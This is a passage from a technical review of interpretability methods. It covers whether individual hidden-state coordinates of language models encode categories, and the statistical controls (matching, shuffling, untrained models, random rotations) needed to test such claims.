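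Held-out texts are a weaker test if they come from the same source as the original texts. If all the recipes come from one website, the held-out recipes share its layout and style, so a coordinate that tracks the website will pass as one that tracks recipes. Testing on texts from a different source is harder to pass, and coordinates of BERT have failed this test badly.

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, recorded BERT's final hidden state at the special token before each of about 625,000 sentences from four datasets. The state has 768 coordinates, which they call "neurons". Among questions from the website Quora, those with the highest values at coordinate 221 asked about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, the sentences with the highest values described dated historical events, and among sentences from novels, they described people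 taking things out of pockets and briefcases. Each dataset alone would have supported a different, confident interpretation of the coordinate.

The researchers then labelled sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a coordinate, a random direction or chance had selected them. Two annotators both found a pattern for 20 of 25 coordinates, but for only 4 of 29 random sets of sentences. On average, a coordinate had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this by the geometry of the hidden states. Each dataset occupies its own region, and similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours and to share something that depends on the dataset.

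Coordinates were somewhat related to content. In the novels, about 27% of the coordinate-word pairs that the study examined showed a steady relationship, with the word becoming more or less frequent as the coordinate's value rose. Only 7.4% did so in both the novels and the Wikipedia passages. A coordinate that passes the test on a second dataset is therefore much more convincing than one that passes on more texts from the first, though both datasets can still share a confound. For example, code has more brackets than recipes do, whichever dataset it comes from.

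### Matching the categories on everything else

Length, token position, word frequency and formatting all affect hidden states, and any of them can differ between categories. Nalagatla and colleagues, for instance, had to discard groups made up mostly of tokens that hardly appeared in the model's training data. Such tokens cluster tightly because they are untrained, regardless of their meaning.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, show that a confound can completely explain a result. Their linear probes at layer 32 of Qwen3-14B distinguished deductive, inductive and abductive problems, drawn from three benchmarks, with 100% accuracy. Accuracy fell to chance after the researchers removed the part of the hidden states predictable from the problem's source, the number of answer options and the length of the response.

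The result is a good argument for matching, but it doesn't show that the hidden states lack information about reasoning. Each type of reasoning came from its own benchmark, so removing the source also removes the type, and accuracy had to fall to chance whether or not the hidden states contained that information. No later adjustment can separate two properties that always occur together, so the texts themselves have to include deductive problems in several formats, or code and prose of the same length from the same web pages.

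Shuffling can control for a confound that varies within the categories. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will succeed. States from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives all states at a position the same random label, and a probe can learn these labels only by recognising the position. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves any advantage that position gives. At the layers the study focuses on, all 50 probes beat this second control, by an average of 0.284 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

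The same method works for a single coordinate. We can sort the texts into groups of similar length with the same final token and shuffle the labels only within each group. A reply in *I analyzed hidden-state dynamics across 7 open-weight LLMs*, a discussion on the Hugging Face forum, also suggests trying to predict the category from the metadata alone. If length and punctuation give an AUC of 0.95, a coordinate with an AUC of 0.93 needs no further explanation. However, matching can only control for differences that someone has thought of.

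### Untrained models

Another control is to run the same texts through a model with the same architecture but random weights. This shows how much of a result comes from the architecture and the input rather than from training.

Features can appear interpretable even in a model with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomised weights. (Nalagatla and colleagues cite this work under other authors' names.) A language model wrote a description of each sampled feature, then used it to judge which highlighted tokens activated the feature. In many settings, the descriptions worked about as well for the random models as for the trained ones. Their performance fell to chance only when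 Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random embedding at each occurrence.

Features from the random models mostly responded to one or a few tokens, whereas features from the trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. A random network evidently preserves much of the information about which words are in the text, and that is enough to distinguish code from recipes.

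*Dead Salmons* applies this control to probes, using 100 random versions of each model. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of trained BERT, but they did not beat the random versions by a statistically significant margin at any layer. Probes for parts of speech did so only in the middle layers. In a third experiment, the researchers kept the trained embeddings of Pythia-160m and randomised only the layers above them, then predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. Keeping the trained embeddings makes this baseline more informative than a fully random model, because it isolates what the layers contribute.

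The control is easier to pass for the 50-token categories of Nalagatla and colleagues, because random embeddings place "cat" no closer to "dog" than to "tax", and a single token has no surrounding words to indicate its category. In two untrained models, no coordinate reached 0.75 for any of the 175 categories, but in a third, at least one coordinate did so for 11 of them. Nalagatla and colleagues conclude that the structure requires training, which seems right.

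Comparing a trained model with an untrained one shows that training put the category into the hidden states, but it doesn't show whether training put the category into a single coordinate. An untrained model lacks these categories along every direction, not just along its coordinates, and rotating either model's hidden states wouldn't change whether they contain the categories. A trained model would therefore beat an untrained one on this test even if its axes were arbitrary.

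### Random rotations

A coordinate can pass all the controls so far even if the axes are arbitrary. In the earlier example of texts that differ in only four ways, the roughly 270 near-perfect "code coordinates" would all beat shuffled labels and succeed on new texts. Only rotating the axes can show that these coordinates aren't special.

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou et al., 2017) describes a standard way to draw a random rotation, which is to fill a d × d matrix with normally distributed random numbers, then make its columns perpendicular, one after another, with length 1. To test a stream, we apply the same rotation at every layer and repeat the search. We then compare the best original coordinate with the best rotated one. Comparing it with an average random direction would be unfair, because the original coordinate was selected as the best of thousands.

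Researchers compared units with random directions in image networks before they did so in language models, and the early results conflict. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked at the images that gave a unit its highest values, such as handwritten digits with a similar stroke. The images that gave random combinations of units their highest values looked just as coherent. They concluded that the meaning lies in the space as a whole rather than in individual units.

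Four years later, Bau and colleagues repeated the comparison with a numerical score. They trained AlexNet to recognise places and studied the 256 units of its last convolutional layer. For each unit, they marked the parts of every image where its activity was in the top 0.5%, and measured the overlap with regions that people had labelled as concepts such as lamps or grass. A unit counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap was more than 4% of the combined area. Randomly rotating the layer preserved its information but reduced the number of different concepts with a detector by 80%. Partial rotations caused smaller losses. The extended version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), adds that for most concepts the best single unit matches better than the best rotated one.

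Szegedy and colleagues and Bau and colleagues probably disagree largely because they used different methods. Szegedy and colleagues judged by eye a few images that produced the strongest responses, and almost any direction has top examples that resemble one another. Bau and colleagues used all the images and penalised a unit for responding in the wrong places. Their result doesn't settle the matter for language models, because AlexNet's units pass through a nonlinear function individually, like MLP neurons but unlike residual stream coordinates.

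Units can also be more interpretable than random directions without being the most interpretable directions. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) searched image networks for directions that don't line up with single units and found some more interpretable than the units.

The study of BERT is more relevant here because its "neurons" are hidden-state coordinates. Bolukbasi and colleagues found patterns for 20 of 25 coordinates (80%) and 27 of 33 random directions (82%). The patterns covered an average of 6.8 of the ten top sentences for coordinates and 6.9 for random directions. We would expect similar results like these if coordinates were no more interpretable than random directions. But with so few cases, the difference in percentages is uncertain by about 20 points either way, and the image studies suggest that top sentences are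 a crude measure.

Rotating the hidden states is an informative test only for a method that reads coordinates one at a time. In the Hugging Face discussion, the original poster rotated the hidden states of several small models, found that linear probes kept almost all their accuracy, and inferred that the information isn't in individual coordinates. The reply points out that the result depends on whether the probes were retrained. A retrained linear probe should do about as well as before, because it can rotate its weights too. A probe with fixed weights can fail badly, because it is now reading different directions. Both results would occur whether or not one coordinate carried the whole category, so neither is evidence about individual coordinates.

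Outlier coordinates can also distort the comparison between original and randomly rotated coordinates. If one of 4,096 coordinates has a standard deviation of 100 and the rest have 1, a random rotation spreads the large one over all the new coordinates. This raises their standard deviation to about 1.85 and cuts a typical separation almost in half. The original coordinates would then separate the category better only because most of the noise was in one of them. To check for this, we can divide every coordinate by its standard deviation before rotating, which doesn't change the AUC of any original coordinate. If the original coordinates lose their advantage, it came from the outlier rather than the category.

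*Dead Salmons* lists random rotations of the residual stream among the controls that need the least compute, since they reuse the recorded hidden states and require no retraining. Studies of single coordinates still rarely use them. Nalagatla and colleagues compare their scores with those from random token sets and untrained models, but not with those from rotated axes.

### A procedure for testing one claimed stream

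Suppose someone claims that a certain coordinate is a stream for code.

1. Before looking at any new results, write down the model, the comparison texts, the token to read and the range of layers. Also fix a score. A suitable one is the lowest AUC over the chosen layers, with the sign set so that code should be high. It is large only if the coordinate separates the categories at every one of those layers and in the same direction.

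2. Collect code and other text from at least two sources. Match the categories on length, final token and formatting, and check how well these properties predict the category by themselves.

3. Divide the first source into a search half and a test half, with every document entirely in one half. Keep the second source for testing. If the claim comes from an earlier study, make sure that none of its texts are in either test set.

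4. Score all coordinates on the search half and keep the best index and its sign. If the claimed coordinate doesn't come first, record its rank and test it as well.

5. Score the chosen coordinate on both test sets without changing anything. Resample whole documents to see how uncertain the scores are.

6. Shuffle the test labels 999 times within the matched groups, moving each trajectory as a whole. If the real score isn't clearly higher than the shuffled ones, the separation could be luck and the claim fails here.

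7. Run the same texts through versions of the model with trained embeddings and random layers, and repeat steps 4 and 5. If these do as well, the coordinate may only reflect which words the texts contain.

8. Draw 199 random rotations. For each one, rotate all layers in the same way, choose the best new coordinate on the search half and score it on the test sets. The p-value is (1 + the number of rotations that do at least as well as the original axes)/200. Repeat this after dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation on the search half.

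9. If the project tests many categories, correct for their number. With 175 categories and a 5% threshold, about nine would pass by luck. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by 175, which would require at least 3,499 shuffles or rotations per category to reach a small enough p-value.

A coordinate that passes steps 5 to 7 but fails step 8 can still be a convenient detector for code. In that case, code is easy to detect from this model's hidden states, and the coordinate is one of many directions that would work.

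## Plots of coordinates across layers

Two studies have plotted raw coordinates across the layers of trained models. The first, from February 2025, describes how the coordinates of Llama 3.1 8B behave on ordinary text, without sorting the text into categories. The second, the Amazon study of signs, colours its lines by domain. Neither study repeated its plots with rotated axes, so we have to work out which patterns would appear along any direction.

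### Growth, signs and correlations in Llama 3.1 8B

Fernando and Guitchounts took their 1,000 samples from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The 63 steps between their 64 readings contain 32 attention updates and 31 MLP updates, because the last MLP update comes after the final reading.

Most coordinates have small values in the early layers and larger ones later. We should expect this growth by default, because updates that ignore a coordinate's current value increase its size on average, whatever their sign, since their squares add up. The sum of 64 unrelated updates of equal size is typically eight times as large as one of them. To keep the size constant, each layer would have to remove part of what earlier layers wrote. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Fernando and Guitchounts called the growth surprising, because attention and the MLP could equally well have written negative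 values and kept the hidden state at a stable size, but a negative update shrinks a coordinate only if its current value is positive.

The evidence that coordinates tend to keep their sign is a plot of each coordinate's average over all 1,000 samples, with the coordinates sorted by their average at the last reading. These averages don't show how texts differ. Also, if a coordinate's average were a running sum of unrelated random steps of equal size, its sign halfway through the model would match its final sign 75% of the time by chance.

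The correlations are more informative because they compare texts. A high correlation between a coordinate's values at two neighbouring readings means that texts with above-average values at the first reading mostly have above-average values at the second. These correlations start above 0.8 and rise with depth. They are higher for steps with an attention update than for steps with an MLP update.

Mutual information between neighbouring readings fell sharply in the early layers, even though the correlations rose. Mutual information measures how much one value reveals about another, including through nonlinear relationships. If the values followed bell curves, the two measures would rise together. A correlation of 0.8 would correspond to 0.74 bits, and one of 0.95 to 1.68 bits. Fernando and Guitchounts suggest that the model spreads information over more coordinates and favours simpler, linear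 features in later layers. There may be a simpler explanation. At the start of the model, a coordinate's value depends only on the last token of the text, so samples that end in the same token have identical values. One value can therefore be enough to identify the token and predict most of the next value, even if the two aren't linearly related. After attention mixes in information from the rest of each text, the values identify the token less exactly.

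### Why every direction looks continuous

The running sum makes neighbouring values similar along any direction, whether or not it is a coordinate. If x is the hidden state's value along a chosen direction and u is the update's value along the same direction, then

x(l+1) = x(l) + u(l).

Let r be the standard deviation of u across texts divided by the standard deviation of x. If the update is uncorrelated with the current value, the correlation between x(l) and x(l+1) is

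1/√(1 + r²).

An r of 0.33 gives a correlation of 0.95. The correlation is still 0.80 when r is 0.75, that is, when a single update varies three quarters as much as the sum of everything before it. By the same formula, the higher correlations across attention suggest that attention's updates are smaller than the MLP's relative to the hidden state.

The continuity is compatible with the lack of a privileged basis because the formula holds equally for rotated axes, although Fernando and Guitchounts describe it as holding "despite" that lack.

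A coordinate's values can also be highly correlated between neighbouring layers but almost uncorrelated between the first and last layers. If each layer's update is unrelated to the values before it, the correlation between two distant layers is the product of the correlations for each pair of neighbouring layers between them.

| Correlation per step | r, the update's relative size | Correlation over 63 steps | Growth in standard deviation |
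| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.53 | 1.9-fold |
| 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 3.6-fold |
| 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 25-fold |
| 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.001 | 760-fold |

The last two columns are reciprocals of each other. When updates are unrelated to the early value, the late value is the early value plus uncorrelated additions, so the correlation between the two equals the early standard deviation divided by the late one. The early difference between two texts is still present at the end, but the later additions obscure it. In GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 48 layers, the length of the hidden state grows by about 4.5% per layer, or roughly eightfold across all layers. If the variation between texts grows at the same rate and the updates are unrelated to it, the correlation between the first and last layers would be about 0.12.

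If a coordinate's values in adjacent layers have a correlation of 0.95, a plot can show a smooth line for every text even though the order of the texts at the last layer is almost unrelated to their order at the first. The coordinate could track punctuation in the first layers and verb tense in the last without a visible break in the plot.

Real updates depend on what came before. If each layer also shrinks or amplifies the current value by a fixed factor, the correlation between distant layers is still the product of the correlations between neighbouring layers, but the correlations no longer match the growth. The product rule fails when something outside the coordinate keeps pushing it in the same direction. For example, successive layers can detect from other coordinates, or from other tokens through attention, that a text is code, and each can add that information to the same coordinate.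 If such a lasting property of the text accounts for 90% of the coordinate's variance at every layer, and fresh noise accounts for the other 10%, the correlation is 0.9 between neighbouring layers and also 0.9 between the first and the last.

If neighbouring readings of a coordinate correlate at 0.9, the first and last readings could correlate at 0.001 or at 0.9. A coordinate is a much better candidate for a stream in the second case. Telling the two cases apart requires correlating distant readings directly, and covering every pair takes 2,016 correlations per coordinate instead of 63. The published analysis covers only neighbouring readings, but the same recordings would be enough to compute the other correlations.

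One experiment in the study bears on whether updates depend on the current state. Fernando and Guitchounts moved hidden states to various points in the plane of the first two principal components and let the model continue from there. Over the next 12 readings, states displaced in early layers drifted back towards their original positions, but they had not returned to their normal trajectory by the end of the model. The original paper described the recovery as more robust at layers 7, 15 and 23 than at layer 0. The later conference version reports a pull towards the original position at layers 0 and 7 but not at later layers, and calls the result preliminary. Since the experiment displaced whole hidden states, it can't show whether the model restores any single coordinate.

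### The claimed rotations

Fernando and Guitchounts also claimed in the original paper that individual coordinates rotate. For each coordinate, they plotted the value on the horizontal axis and its change from one reading to the next on the vertical axis, then followed the point through the model. The point went round 10.74 times on average, compared with about zero times after they shuffled the order of the layers. They likened the paths to unstable periodic orbits, which in dynamical systems are loops that a system follows for a while and then leaves. In their post, they conceded that the paths "weren't exactly smooth".

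When a coordinate's value is plotted horizontally and its change vertically, the rotation mostly follows from the definitions. The point moves right when it is above the horizontal axis, because the value is rising, and left when it is below. Any value that keeps rising and falling therefore goes round clockwise. For example, suppose the values repeat the sequence 0, 1, 0, −1, and the change at each reading is half the difference between the next value and the previous one. The points are then (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, −1) and (−1, 0), which make one full turn every four readings. Counting rotations is therefore close to counting how often the value rises and falls.

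Shuffling is a weak control here because it removes the connection between a value's change and where the value goes next. If we shuffle the pairs of value and change after computing them, clockwise and anticlockwise jumps cancel on average, and the expected count is zero for any data. Smooth and jagged curves will both always exceed that count, so we can't use the comparison to tell whether a transformer's coordinates rotate more than any other fluctuating quantity.

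Even pure noise produces about as many turns as Fernando and Guitchounts found. Suppose the 64 values are independent draws from a bell curve centred on zero, with the change defined as before. Neighbouring values have opposite signs half the time, and each time the point crosses the vertical axis. About 85% of these crossings are clockwise and 15% anticlockwise, a net excess of 0.71 per crossing, and two net crossings make a full turn. The expected number of clockwise turns is

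63 × 0.5 × 0.71 / 2 ≈ 11.

They may count turns slightly differently, and the readings in a real trajectory are neither independent nor always centred on zero. Still, an average of 10.74 turns hardly needs a special explanation. The calculation also suggests that they shuffled finished pairs, since shuffling the values and then recomputing the changes would probably have left many turns in place.

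A better control would still be a running sum, but with each update multiplied by +1 or −1 at random. This preserves the size of the step at every depth but removes any coordination between steps. If real trajectories turned more often or more regularly than these artificial ones, the difference would be a property of the model. Repeating the count in randomly rotated axes would then show whether the difference depended on the original coordinates.

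The conference version omits the claim. In it, Fernando and Guitchounts keep the growth, the correlations and the experiment with displaced states, but leave out the rotations and the periodic orbits.

### How growth fans the lines out

Hidden states get larger with depth, so the lines in a plot of raw values usually start close together and spread out towards the right. If the lines are coloured by category, a category can seem to emerge gradually even if the coordinate separates it no better at the end than at the start. Growth in later layers can also hide a difference that appeared early.

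This example uses two invented coordinates, A and B, in a model where the standard deviation within each category grows by 5% per reading. The gap between the averages for code and other text grows at the same rate in A but stays at 2 in B.

| Reading | Standard deviation | Gap in A | AUC of A | Gap in B | AUC of B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 2.0 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 0.64 | 2.0 | 0.69 |
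| 43 | 7.8 | 3.9 | 0.64 | 2.0 | 0.57 |
| 64 | 21.6 | 10.8 | 0.64 | 2.0 | 0.53 |

On raw axes, A stands out because the gap between the averages grows to 10.8. B has the only good separation in the table, but it is hard to see because it occurs at the first readings, where all the lines are close together near zero.

Rescaling each layer removes the fan. The simplest way is to divide all values at a layer by one number, such as their standard deviation over all texts. Subtracting each coordinate's average at each layer then removes the path that all texts share, which otherwise takes up much of the plot. Neither step changes the order of the texts, so the AUC of every coordinate stays the same. After both steps, A would show two bands that overlap heavily at every layer, and B would show two bands that start apart and merge.

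Another option is to divide each hidden state by its root mean square, which is roughly the normalization the next layer applies to its input. The rescaled values are closer to what the model computes with, but rescaling can change the order of the texts because their hidden states differ in norm. It also makes every coordinate depend on the outliers. If one of 4,096 coordinates has a value of 100 and the others have values around 1, the root mean square is 1.86. If the large value falls to 50 at the next layer, the root mean square drops to 1.27, and every other coordinate grows by 46% in magnitude on the rescaled plot, although its original value hasn't changed.

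Growth also complicates comparisons between successive whole vectors. Fernando and Guitchounts found that the hidden state moves further per step as depth increases, most steeply in the final third of the model, while the cosine between successive states rises. Both can be true because the steps grow more slowly than the vector. A step of 5 at right angles to a vector of length 10 gives a cosine of 0.89, and a step of 20 at right angles to a vector of length 100 gives 0.98. Whether the late layers appear to change the representation most or least therefore depends on whether one measures distance or cosine.

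### The diamond lattice

In the Amazon study, Nalagatla and colleagues first ran 20 unrelated prompts through Qwen 3.5-4B and plotted all 2,560 coordinates across its 32 layers, for a total of 51,200 lines on one set of axes. The lines form a banded lattice of diamond shapes that widens with depth and looks the same for every prompt.

In the first version of the study, from June 2026, Nalagatla wrote that this expanding structure emerges only through training. Nalagatla corrected this in a later version, reporting that models with random weights, including an image model and an audio model, also produce the lattice when given the same inputs. Their lattice is symmetric and evenly dense, and training adds a narrow pinch, uneven bands and a lopsided shape. In the October 2026 revision, Nalagatla kept this account and described the lattice as an effect of overlaying many lines rather than a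 path that any individual coordinate follows.

The way the plot is drawn may account for much of the pattern. The study's plots of single coordinates use an axis that is linear near zero and logarithmic further out in both directions. On such an axis, most values can end up in one band above zero and another below, with few in between. If a coordinate changes sign between two layers, its line runs straight across the gap. Thousands of these lines, some going up and some down, form an X between each pair of adjacent layers, and a row of Xs encloses a row of diamonds. If the overlaid plot uses the same axis, the pattern would appear as long as many coordinates change sign now and then, as they would in a random network.

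The lattice also looks the same for every prompt, which isn't surprising. With all the lines in one colour, the plot mainly shows how the values are distributed at each layer and how far they typically move. A text's topic, such as cooking or code, affects which coordinates are high, but the overlay hides this. For the same reason, a random rotation of the hidden states would probably give a similar lattice, though spreading the outlier coordinates over all the axes might remove some of the unevenness. The pinch and the bands show that training changes the distribution of values, but not that any coordinate represents a category.

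### Four coordinates coloured by domain

The plot that comes closest to testing whether coordinates act as streams shows four coordinates of the same kind of hidden state. Each of 200 prompts has its own line, coloured by domain. The first version has two panels per coordinate, one for the running value and one for the update that each layer adds. Nalagatla and colleagues describe each coordinate as following its own path, consistent within a domain and uncorrelated with the other coordinates. This plot led them to study coordinates one at a time.

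A coordinate's path can be consistent within a domain without separating it from other domains, if all prompts follow nearly the same path. Separation depends on how large the distance between domains is relative to the spread within them. One could measure this by reporting, for each layer, the share of the variance across prompts that domain accounts for. With 200 prompts in five domains, this share would average 2% for an unrelated coordinate, so a share of 50% would suggest that the coordinate is related to domain. The plot includes no such measure, and its logarithmic axis makes distances hard to judge by eye because a gap between 10 and 20 takes up as much height as one between 1,000 and 2,000.

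Nalagatla and colleagues give no rule for choosing these four coordinates out of 2,560. If they chose them at random and all four separated the domains, we could infer that many coordinates do, since four out of four would be unlikely if fewer than about half did. If they chose them because they looked good, the plot shows only that such coordinates exist.

With 200 prompts, luck alone probably would not separate the colours cleanly. If there were five domains of 40 prompts each, and we searched all 2,560 coordinates at one layer for the best separation of any one domain from the rest, coordinates unrelated to domain would typically produce a top AUC of about 0.71. The colours would still overlap a great deal at that level, so clean separation would need a real difference between the domains, though that difference might only be in prompt length or final token.

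The other part of the description, that coordinates are uncorrelated, doesn't favour the original axes either. Nalagatla and colleagues measured how much information the sign of one coordinate gives about the sign of another, using 1,000 random pairs in each of four models. The highest model average was 0.0036 bits out of a possible 1. For two signs that are each positive half the time, this is equivalent to agreeing 53.5% of the time instead of 50%. Randomly rotated axes are also weakly correlated when the hidden states vary in many directions, so weak correlation alone can't identify axes selected by training.

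A more informative plot would take little extra work. It could show, for example, the coordinates ranked 1st, 10th, 100th and 1,000th by separation on half of the prompts, with only the other half plotted. Next to each, it could show the coordinate of the same rank after a random rotation, on the same rescaled axes. Readers could then see how quickly separation falls off after the best few coordinates, and whether it falls off differently in the model's own coordinates than in the rotated ones.

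## Ranking coordinates on labelled text

Scoring every coordinate against labelled examples can also show how few coordinates are enough to identify a category. The first studies did this with word vectors and recurrent networks, before transformers became standard. More recent studies mostly predict categories from the whole vector, or delete coordinates and measure how much worse the model performs.

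### Word vectors and the SEMCAT categories

GloVe, an algorithm from 2014, gives each word a single fixed vector based on the words that occur near it. In *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* (2017), Şenel, Utlu and colleagues trained it on the English Wikipedia to get 300 coordinates for each of the 50,000 most frequent words. For labels, they compiled SEMCAT, a dataset of 6,559 words in 110 categories such as metals, cooking and geography.

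They scored every coordinate for every category with the Bhattacharya distance. It compares two bell curves, one fitted to the category's words and the other to the rest of the vocabulary. With means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, it is

¼ ln[¼(σ₁²/σ₂² + σ₂²/σ₁² + 2)] + ¼(μ₁ − μ₂)²/(σ₁² + σ₂²).

The second term grows with the gap between the means, and the first with the difference in spread. For example, words for cars have almost the same mean as the whole vocabulary in coordinate 133 (−0.08 and −0.04), but a standard deviation of 0.15 instead of 0.35. The distance is about 0.16, nearly all of it from the spread. With equal spreads, the same distance would require an AUC of 0.79, but here the AUC is only about 0.46, close to guessing. The car words lie in the middle of the coordinate's range, where a threshold can't pick them out. A high Bhattacharya distance therefore doesn't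 guarantee a visible gap between categories. (Nalagatla and colleagues' more recent sign score does require the category to lean to one side.)

Some GloVe coordinates were linked mainly to one category, and others were weakly linked to many. Coordinate 2 mostly separated the sciences, while coordinate 45 separated housing, rooms and sciences. Mathematical words stood out in a few coordinates, but words for animals and tools were spread over many.

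Şenel and colleagues also gave each coordinate an interpretability score. For a category with n words, they calculated the percentage that ranked among the 5n highest or 5n lowest words on the coordinate, and they kept the result for the best category. GloVe coordinates averaged 12.0%, or about 11 words from a category of 91, while random vectors averaged 5.1%. A random coordinate should score only about 1% on any given category, so most of the 5.1% comes from choosing the best of 110 categories in two directions.

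Random vectors, like an untrained model, hold no information about categories in any direction, so rotated GloVe vectors would have been a better baseline. Şenel and colleagues mention a result by Zobnin (2017) that suggests what to expect from rotated vectors. Under a different measure of interpretability, a rotation can move interpretability from one coordinate to another without changing the total.

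Combining coordinates worked much better. In a separate test, the researchers weighted the coordinates for each category using 60% of its words, then used those weights to find the other 40%. They found more of these words with the 25 coordinates that had the largest weights than by projecting onto the category's average vector, even when the projection used all 300 coordinates.

### The sentiment unit

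The best-known success for a single coordinate comes from a recurrent network, which reads text step by step and carries a vector of values forward. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained one with 4,096 units to predict the next byte, roughly the next character, in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They then fitted a linear classifier to the network's final values to tell positive reviews from negative ones. With few labelled examples, the classifier worked best with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, which suggested that only a few units mattered. They examined how much each unit contributed and found one that tracked sentiment.

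With a single threshold, this unit classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units. This is much better evidence than a high AUC alone, because the unit does almost as well as the best direction the classifier could learn. If the sentiment direction were random relative to the axes, and every unit had equal, independent noise, the best of 4,096 units would be right only about 53% of the time. Real noise doesn't meet these assumptions, and a network trained only on reviews may vary so strongly with sentiment that many directions would do well. Radford and colleagues didn't test rotated axes, but they found that fixing the unit's value changed the sentiment of the reviews the network wrote.

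The network's architecture gives it a reason to keep sentiment in one unit. It is a variant of the LSTM, a recurrent network that updates each unit of its memory separately:

new value = gate × old value + gated input.

Each unit has its own gate, a number between 0 and 1. Suppose one unit holds the sentiment and another records whether a quotation is open. When the quotation ends, the network can set the second unit's gate to 0 and leave the first at 1. If we rotated the two axes by 45 degrees, each unit would hold a mixture of both facts. No pair of gates could then erase one fact and keep the other, because a gate can only shrink its own unit's value.

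A transformer's residual stream has no such gates, and its additions don't favour any axes. The sentiment unit shows that training can put a category into one coordinate when the architecture favours the axes, but it is therefore much weaker evidence about models like Llama.

### Ranking by a probe's weights

For most properties of words, no single unit encodes nearly all the information. In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) therefore ranked all the units of a network by how heavily a probe relied on them. The networks were LSTMs for translation and language modelling, and the probes predicted properties of each word, such as its part of speech.

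The probe is a logistic regression on all units, with penalties on both the absolute and the squared weights. The absolute penalty favours a few large weights, while the squared penalty lets similar units share the weight. For each tag, such as "verb", the researchers sorted the units by the size of their weights, from largest to smallest, and took the top units that together held a small percentage of the tag's total weight. They then raised the percentage in steps and ranked the units by the order in which they first appeared for any tag.

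To check the ranking, they kept only the top or bottom tenth of the units. They tested the original probe with all other units set to zero, and also trained a new probe on the kept units. The accuracies for English parts of speech were as follows.

| | Translation network | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All units | 93.5% | 92.9% |
| Original probe, top tenth | 69.8% | 54.2% |
| Original probe, bottom tenth | 15.8% | 18.4% |
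| New probe, top tenth | 89.1% | 85.8% |
| New probe, bottom tenth | 80.6% | 62.4% |

The ranking's excellent results with the original probe come from a nearly circular test, since units with tiny weights can't contribute much to the probe that gave them those weights. A new probe scored 80.6% using the 200 lowest-ranked units in the translation network, compared with 14.3% for a probe whose penalty had forced all its weights to zero. The lowest-ranked units evidently held much information that the original probe didn't need, probably because other units held it too.

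A weight can mislead in several ways. If two coordinates are nearly identical, the penalty may put most of the weight on one, leaving the other ranked last. A coordinate with values ten times as large needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect. And a coordinate unrelated to the category can get a large weight because it cancels noise in another. In *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020) suspected that such problems make ranking coordinates by weight less reliable than ranking them by how well they predict the category.

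Dalvi and colleagues still found clear differences between properties when they counted the units that held a quarter of each tag's total weight. Names of months needed a couple of units and full stops fewer than ten, while nouns, verbs and adjectives needed several dozen. The ten words with the strongest response in one "month" unit were nine months and "presidential". Durrani and colleagues (2020) later applied the same ranking to BERT and other transformers, and again found small sets of coordinates that predicted linguistic properties. Predicting word forms took fewer coordinates than predicting syntax.

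Antverg and Belinkov (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, objected that studies of this kind do not separate the quality of the probe from the quality of the ranking. A good probe can be accurate even with badly chosen coordinates, which hides a bad ranking. It is fairer to train the same kind of probe on the top coordinates of each ranking, with random coordinates as a baseline.

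They also pointed out that a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. An experiment by Dalvi and colleagues illustrates this. Besides ranking units with a part-of-speech probe, they ranked them without labels, by training several networks on different data and looking for units whose values correlated strongly with those of some unit in another network. Setting the top 50 of about 2,000 units in this second ranking to zero reduced translation quality by 15 to 20 points on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. Setting the bottom 50 to zero reduced it by half a point. Removing units in the probe's order did less damage than removing them in the order of the second ranking.

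The second ranking is also relevant to whether axes are arbitrary. If they were arbitrary, we would not expect a unit in one network to match a single unit in another. Strong matches would suggest that the networks shared some axes, but showing this would require a comparison with rotated copies. In an LSTM, the separate gates could explain such matches.

### Choosing coordinates that work together

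The ten highest-ranked coordinates may all hold the same information, so Torroba Hennigen and colleagues chose coordinates as a group. Their procedure starts with the coordinate that best predicts a property, then repeatedly adds whichever coordinate improves the prediction most until it has 50. With an ordinary neural probe, selecting 50 of BERT's 768 coordinates this way would require training roughly 38,000 probes for each property.

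They avoided this with a probe they had to fit only once. For each value of a property, such as past or present tense, they fitted a multivariate Gaussian, which is a bell curve in 768 dimensions, defined by a mean for each coordinate and a covariance for each pair. To get the probe for a smaller set of coordinates, they could drop the means and covariances of the others. They then used Bayes' rule to calculate how likely each tense is given the coordinates' values from how likely those values are given each tense. The researchers used one part of the data to fit the Gaussians, a second to choose coordinates and a third to score them.

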